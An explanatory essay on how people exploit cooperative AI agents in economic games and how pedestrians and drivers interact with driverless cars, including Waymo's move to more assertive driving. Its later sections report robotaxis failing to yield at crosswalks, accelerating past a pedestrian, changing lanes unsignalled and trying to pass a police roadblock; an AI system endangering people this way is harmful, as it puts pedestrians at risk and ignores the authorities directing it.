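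Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points in such a game, compared with 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 for one who always defects. Always cooperating earns more than always defecting when the chance of another round is above (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

The 234 participants each played seven games. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, one with no chat, one with a chat before each game, and one with a chat before every round. A fourth group played with other people and could chat before every round. The model nearly always cooperated in the first round and rarely defected first, and tit-for-tat best described its play in all three of its groups.

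Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds, and about 40 per cent of people were best described as always defecting. If the model did play tit-for-tat, these people were giving up about 45 points a game. They were trying to exploit an agent that punished exploitation, perhaps because they didn't know it would. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three, as one would expect if some people worked out how the model played.

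One chat before each game raised people's cooperation to 84 per cent, and constant defection nearly disappeared. Chatting before every round raised cooperation only to 85 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation is enough because the model is predictable: it opens cooperatively, keeps to the rule it states and seldom defects first. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not vary the model's predictability. The group without chat also played at a different university from the two groups that chatted with the model.

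People who could chat before every round cooperated with the model about 8 percentage points more often than with other people, but the difference was no longer clear in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos did not test human pairs without chat, so it is unclear whether 49 per cent was unusually low.

### Meeting once

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat protects an agent no better than unconditional cooperation, because the agent has no later move in which to respond. People who cared only about their own payoff would defect against either. But many people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, and Karpus, Krüger and colleagues investigated whether they treat machines the same way in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021).

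They ran nine experiments with 1,975 participants in the United States. Each person played one game once, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent, and knew which. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had done in the same position. The first four experiments used these games:

- *Trust.* The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.
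- *Prisoner's dilemma.* Mutual cooperation earns 70 each and mutual defection 30 each. A lone defector gets 100 and the other player nothing.
- *Chicken.* This is similar, but mutual defection earns nothing, and a cooperator who meets a defector still gets 20.
- *Stag Hunt.* Mutual cooperation earns 100 each. Anyone who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

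Participants also predicted what their partner would do:

| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

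People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from other people, so mistrust can't explain why they cooperated with it less. The difference was largest among second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. About three of them cooperated for every one who defected when the partner was human, but only one cooperated for every two who defected when the partner was an AI.

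The evidence from the other games is weaker. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, cooperation was 13 percentage points lower with the AI. Karpus and colleagues count both differences as significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.028 and 0.025), but on a two-sided test both p-values would be about 0.05, the usual threshold.

The Stag Hunt helps explain people's motives. A player who expects the other to cooperate earns 100 by cooperating and only 50 by defecting, but defecting leaves the other player with nothing. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a person, whereas many would have defected if they had mainly wanted to beat it. They took advantage of the AI's expected cooperation when they could gain from doing so, and otherwise mostly cooperated.

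In Reciprocity, a newly designed game, the first player could hand the decision to a second player, who could either end the game or do the first player a kindness by handing the decision back, at some risk and with nothing extra to gain. The first player then either split four stars equally or kept them all. When the partner had handed the decision back, 43 per cent of first players split the stars with a human and 22 per cent did so with an AI. The groups were small, at about 50 people each. Players who kept all the stars felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

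The guilt ratings are limited because they come only from people who chose to exploit their partner, and far more people exploited the AI than exploited a person. Some who would have felt guilty about exploiting a person cooperated instead and left no rating. People also gave their ratings after choosing, so low guilt may have been a way to justify the choice as much as a reason for it.

People may not expect every machine to cooperate as much as a human would. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports an experiment in which people expected ChatGPT's decisions to be self-serving and cooperated less in all five games, including the Stag Hunt. Making an agent predictably cooperative could help with such people, since they defect to protect themselves, but it would not deter those who expect cooperation and want to exploit it.

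### An agent that sometimes breaks its word

The agents in these single games all cooperated at human rates. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) varied how cooperative the agent was. The participants, 1,152 students in China, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and knew they had a new partner in each round. The two players exchanged four messages before each round.

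Some participants played with other people and others with GPT-4 agents. A short description in the prompt made each agent cooperative, fair or selfish. The fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own. The players often agreed to cooperate, but nothing bound them to do so:

| Partner | Partner broke the agreement | Participant broke the agreement |
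|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% |

Participants who knew that their partner was a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as they did with people. They cooperated significantly less often with the always-cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners.

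Defecting earns more than cooperating against any partner in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone can't explain why people cooperated more with fair agents. Beliefs about what is normal might explain it. On average, participants guessed that 54 per cent of others in their position had cooperated with fair agents and 39 per cent with cooperative ones. These guesses predicted participants' own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured.

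The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that unconditional cooperation can attract more exploitation than less reliable cooperation, even when the partner can't retaliate. It doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises. The description in the prompt also affected how the agents wrote and reasoned, so people may not have been responding to the occasional defections.

Unconditional help may still benefit a population as a whole. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner’s dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) modelled human-like agents alongside AI agents. In their mathematical model, AI that helped everyone, including defectors, could lead to more cooperation among the human-like agents than AI that chose whom to help. This result concerns how much cooperation spreads, which is separate from how much the helpful agents lose.

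### The United States and Japan

Most early experiments on exploiting machines took place in Western countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. They used translated instructions and similar stakes, and compared these players with the earlier American participants.

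| | US, with a person | US, with the AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither difference within Japan was statistically significant. Japanese participants who exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did the same, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who exploited a person averaged 1.5.

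The figures do not show that people in Japan treat machines exactly as they treat one another. In the Trust game they cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the AI, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed across the two games. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, at least in the Trust game, where the reduction in the odds of cooperation was about four times as large in the United States as in Japan (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the prisoner's dilemma, there was no clear difference between the countries among people who expected cooperation.

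Readiness to exploit a cooperative machine seems to vary between populations. Karpus and colleagues speculate that this may be because people in Japan, according to earlier findings, are more likely to believe robots can feel emotions. The two groups also took part about two years apart and were recruited through different websites, so they differed in more than nationality.

### Does the machine have anything to lose?

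A player who takes 100 points from a machine instead of leaving it 70 may reasonably think that nobody is worse off. If the machine's points are worthless, calling that choice exploitation is misleading. Most instructions in the 2021 experiments did not say what happened to the AI's points. In two of the replications, participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. But they may have thought that losing a dollar or two would matter less to an institution than to a person.

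Von Schenk and colleagues tested this objection. They first reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 gave no information about the machine's earnings. Only nine paid the earnings to a person.

Their own experiment had 1,198 participants in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the participant. In some groups, the partner had first decided whether to let the participant choose at all, which could be a kind or an unkind act. The groups differed in what they learned about the partner:

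| Partner and recipient of the money | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps the money itself | 13.4% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9.4% |

People made unselfish choices about 15 percentage points less often with a machine than with a human partner when they weren't told what would happen to the machine's earnings. The gap shrank to less than 6 points when the money would go to an uninvolved person. Leaving the earnings unexplained therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap in this experiment. The rest remained even though a person stood to lose just as much, so putting a machine between two people seems to reduce generosity a little.

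The researchers also estimated how much people who were already ahead would give up to raise their partner's payoff by £1. The estimate was about 53 pence for a human partner, about 31 pence for a machine when a person would benefit, and almost nothing for the other machines. Reciprocity followed the same pattern. People rewarded kind acts by machines when a person would benefit, but not when nobody would or when they had no information about who would.

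When people don't know who benefits from a machine's earnings, they may assume whatever is most convenient. In the group without information, 42 per cent said afterwards that nobody received the machine's money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decisions to make, and only 18 per cent gave that answer. An agent that acts for someone may therefore get better treatment if it says so, because its partner can less easily assume that selfishness hurts nobody.

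People sometimes exploit a machine they expect to cooperate, even when a human benefits from its play. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain with an artificial agent that played as a human would and on behalf of a human. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person. In repeated games with a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

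The one-shot result fits the idea that low cooperation in earlier experiments came largely from the belief that machines have nothing to lose. The repeated result is harder to explain this way and seems to conflict with the high cooperation that Anwar and Georgalos found. But players in their games did not know which round would be last, and they cooperated with GPT-5.2 at high rates only when they could talk to it. When players know which round is last, the threat of retaliation weakens as that round approaches, and someone who feels little obligation to a machine has less reason to keep cooperating once the threat is gone.

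## Driverless cars that follow road habits and the people who take advantage

A driverless car has to fit in with drivers and pedestrians it has never encountered, and some of them can save a little time by making it wait. Most of the evidence on fitting in comes from simulators, while the concern that people will take advantage of the cars first came from game theory. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now faces both problems on public streets.

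### Thirty minutes of human driving

Simulated cars trained by self-play have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also pass each other more closely than people would find comfortable, because each reacts as the other would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent this with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, like the one used in Hanabi.

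Cornelisse and Vinitsky used nine-second scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo's sensor cars. The simulator starts every vehicle where it really was and gives it the real vehicle's final position as a goal. A car earns 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal before the scene ends, and is removed if it crashes or leaves the road. They didn't reward cars for keeping a distance or obeying road rules, because they wanted those habits to come from the human data. An imitation model first learned from 200 scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. The cars then trained by self-play in the same scenes, with a small weight (λ = 0.06) on the penalty for deviating from the imitation model.

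In the tests, the other vehicles were either copies of the car or recordings of real drivers:

| Training | Other vehicles | Reached goal, training scenes | Collided, training scenes | Reached goal, new scenes | Collided, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies | 93.4% | 4.0% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| Self-play | Recorded drivers | 72.8% | 24.2% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | Copies | 93.4% | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.4% |
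| Self-play with human penalty | Recorded drivers | 83.8% | 10.1% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The paper's headline figures, a 93 per cent goal rate and a 3 per cent collision rate, are for cars driving among copies of themselves in familiar scenes. With recorded drivers in new scenes, the car collided about one time in seven. The penalty cut these collisions almost by half without worsening results in self-play. It helped most where vehicles had to negotiate. In training scenes where a car's path crossed at least one other, cars trained without the penalty collided with recorded drivers 40 to 65 per cent of the time. For cars trained with it, the collision rate was 5 to 8 percentage points higher with recorded drivers than in self-play.

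Recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the car, so some of these collisions would not have happened with real people. Recordings also can't show how a person would respond to strange driving. The imitation model on its own collided with recorded drivers about as often as the penalty-trained car in new scenes (14.4 per cent), but it reached its goal only 44 per cent of the time.

### More practice and slower driving

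Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with far more practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They also subtracted a point for crashing or leaving the road, and counted separately the collisions that the simulated car caused. With recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes, the results were:

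| Human driving used in training | All collisions | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Even without human data, cars trained by self-play collided with recorded drivers in 2.7 per cent of scenes, down from 27.3 per cent in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the simulator, the reward and the choice of which car to control had all changed. Still, a drop this large suggests that many of the earlier crashes came from too little practice rather than incompatible conventions. Many of the failures in Overcooked had also come from unfamiliar situations.

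Human data slowed the cars, which took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. They also left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Without human data, a car was typically 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position but only 2.4 metres to the side of it, so it differed from people mainly in its speed. Thirty minutes of data reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. Slower driving could account for much of the improvement in safety, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of better habits of giving way.

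Slower driving may also lead to more collisions that the car did not cause. These (the first column minus the second) rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of data. In some of them, a recorded vehicle hit the car from behind, which a real driver might have avoided. In the 200 most difficult scenes, cars trained with human data still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time.

Driving more like a person does not always make a car safer. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) kept self-play close to a large model of human driving and raised a standard realism score to 0.741, from 0.716 for the 2024 method. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, a pure imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored highest for realism, at 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as the car that had used 30 minutes. The best imitators of human play in Hanabi were also poor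 partners.

Road habits also vary from place to place. Waymo (2021) reported that its cars had learned to drive slightly slower up steep hills, as San Francisco residents do. Researchers have begun looking for ways to prepare a car for a new city without recording local drivers, as in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). *TerraZero* (2026) uses no human driving records at all, and trains simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play.

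### Chicken at the crosswalk

A car that fits in with other drivers may still be at a disadvantage with pedestrians. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the crossing as a game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crosswalk, the car and the pedestrian each do better if the other waits, but a collision is the worst result for both.

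Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, give example payoffs for this game. Saving time is worth 1 and losing time costs 1. A collision costs the car 100 and the pedestrian 1,000. The car's payoff comes first:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Car drives on** | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

As on the narrow road, two outcomes are stable. The car drives on and the pedestrian waits, or the car yields and the pedestrian walks. But here the two sides want different conventions.

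Suppose a driver fails to stop with probability *f*, perhaps because of drink or a phone. Walking is then worth

(1 − *f*) × 1 − *f* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*f*

to the pedestrian, and waiting is worth −1. Walking is better only if *f* is below 2/1,001, or about 1 in 500. If one driver in a hundred fails to stop, walking is worth about −9, so the pedestrian waits and the car gains a point. This can happen even when the pedestrian has the right of way.

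If the car is certain to stop, *f* is zero, walking is worth 1, and the pedestrian should always walk. The car then loses a point at every such meeting. The 1-in-500 threshold depends heavily on the assumed penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 100,000, it would be about 1 in 50,000. But if the car always stops, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the pedestrian's decision.

Pedestrians must also know which cars are driverless, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* attributes to Millard-Ball's paper. If they can't tell, they must judge by the average risk across all cars. If human drivers fail once in a hundred times and driverless cars never fail, that average falls below 1 in 500 only when more than 80 per cent of cars are driverless. Waymo's conspicuous roof sensors remove much of this uncertainty.

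Millard-Ball thought some of this could be good. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his summary for city planners, he wrote that pedestrians already give way to cars even when the law favours them. Some of the people who "take advantage" of a cautious car would therefore only be using a right they had given up out of fear. City centres could become better for walking, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. But the trip could be very slow for passengers. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his comparison with "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Planners might respond with fences and stricter enforcement. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another possibility, that people keep driving themselves because a human driver can still win at chicken.

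The model predicts the direction of the change better than its size. In an experiment in Kalantari's doctoral thesis (2023), drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals did not behave as the game's equilibrium predicts.

### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

Şahin and colleagues tested the prediction in virtual reality, where 36 participants delivered pizzas across a busy street. In each trial, participants could walk through a gap in traffic or wait until it was safe and legal to cross. The first vehicle after the gap was either automated or had a human driver. The researchers had told participants that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not.

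The estimated probability of walking into the gap was 26 per cent in front of a human driver and 73 per cent in front of an automated car. Participants could also gesture to ask a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. When Şahin and colleagues kept only the trials in which the human driver would have stopped on request, the probability was 72 per cent with human drivers and 71 per cent with automated cars. This second comparison is less secure because it leaves out 336 of the 860 trials, all with human drivers. People seem to have responded to the risk of being hit, regardless of whether a person or a machine was driving. In the laboratory games, by contrast, many people treated a machine worse than a person even when the two were equally likely to cooperate.

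Headset studies have a serious limitation because participants are in no danger of being hit. In another simulator study, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, seven participants stepped in front of moving cars so often that the researchers excluded them, reasoning that people don't do this in real traffic. Surveys avoid that problem but record only intentions. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a survey in which 493 people in Australia said they would be more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than human-driven ones.

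Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study that found the opposite. Its 180 participants waited longer to cross when the traffic included automated cars. Şahin and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they briefed their own participants, giving them knowledge that pedestrians would otherwise pick up over years. If so, people may become bolder only after they learn that the cars always stop.

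Reports of people exploiting driverless cars on real streets are mostly anecdotes. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* pictures a man in Phoenix crossing against the signal in front of a Waymo, and argues that cyclists and other drivers there are learning to take advantage of the cars in the same way. The article gives no counts. Measuring the problem would also require the total number of encounters and a comparison with how often people step out in front of human drivers at the same places.

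### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo's cars used to be known for their politeness. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it would wait. In December 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand the service in busy San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

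These reasons concern the flow of traffic. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick does not say in Bindley's article that pedestrians were exploiting them. Passengers had also complained about over-cautious driving, which riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) named as one of their main frustrations. The change therefore supports the claim that excessive caution causes problems, but it is not evidence that Millard-Ball's prediction has come true.

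Complaints about crosswalks began before that article. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk within a week. The videos show repeated failures, but not how often they happened, because there is no count of the Waymos that did stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo said it could improve but did not admit to breaking any law. It explained that its cars predict whether a person will cross, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't.

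Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out that many human drivers also failed to stop there. A car that copies local habits can therefore copy local disregard for pedestrians. It then does what other drivers expect but leaves pedestrians worse off than the law intends. There can be a good reason to match nearby cars, since a car that stops alone may invite someone to walk into the next lane, where the other cars aren't stopping. But a city full of robotaxis could also have changed the habit by yielding.

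More recent complaints are also hard to turn into rates. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a car stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a crosswalk, and that Waymo says the car would not have hit her. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that described other close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

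The crash statistics are much stronger evidence, and they favour the cars. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymos had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) reports that Waymo's own study found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

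Neither result shows whether assertive driving is as safe as the older style. Waymo's study, which GrowSF summarised in May 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The institute's study covered fewer, about 50 million, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, so both sets of data probably end before the behaviour that Bindley's witnesses noticed that autumn. Crash counts also leave out people who waited at the kerb because they no longer trusted the car to stop.

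### Predictable without always giving way

An assertive car can still be predictable. Most drivers expect the car ahead to go round a stopped truck, so a Waymo that sits behind it surprises them. Other changes make the cars harder to anticipate. Bindley saw a Waymo change lanes without signalling, and one man told her that a car started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He was crossing at a crosswalk, so he wasn't taking advantage of the car.

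Under the payoffs in the table, if a car stops for half of all pedestrians and nobody can tell which half, *f* is 1/2 and everyone should wait, including those with the right of way. If the car always stops at marked crosswalks and otherwise keeps going unless someone is in danger, people who know the rule can cross safely at the crosswalk and wait elsewhere. But the rule cannot deter a determined jaywalker, who knows the car will still brake for anyone who steps out early enough, anywhere on the street. The car can't credibly threaten to keep going, and it has no later round in which to retaliate, as a tit-for-tat player would.

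Deterrence therefore has to come from outside the car. With a car that always stops, walking is worth 2 points more than waiting, so an expected penalty of more than 2 points would make waiting better. If a fine feels as bad as losing 40 points, the police would have to catch more than one jaywalker in twenty. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, a watching police officer lowered the probability of crossing in front of automated cars by 36 percentage points. But Changing Lanes notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. It doubts that any Western city would let robotaxis identify offenders with their cameras, and puts more hope in social disapproval.

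Rules for the car need enforcement too. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue a ticket because California law did not yet allow them to cite a car without a driver.

Pedestrians may pay more attention to a car's movement than to signals meant to show that it will stop. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, a simulated car sometimes slowed down for traffic lights rather than for the pedestrian. People crossed in front of it in 57 per cent of those trials when it had no signalling system, and in 54 and 57 per cent with two different systems. They apparently took the slowing itself as an invitation to cross. Braking early and firmly for pedestrians, and avoiding similar braking for other reasons where possible, may therefore be clearer than a light.

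Şahin and colleagues mention another proposal, in which the car edges into a pedestrian's personal space without creating a serious risk of a crash. The discomfort could discourage people from stepping out in front of it for fun. It would also frighten slow walkers who have every right to be there, unless the car could reliably tell them apart from people who step out for fun.

Any published rule also needs exceptions, because other people can override it. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one where a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand. At such a junction, a car that obeys the traffic light, as people would normally expect, is doing the wrong thing.
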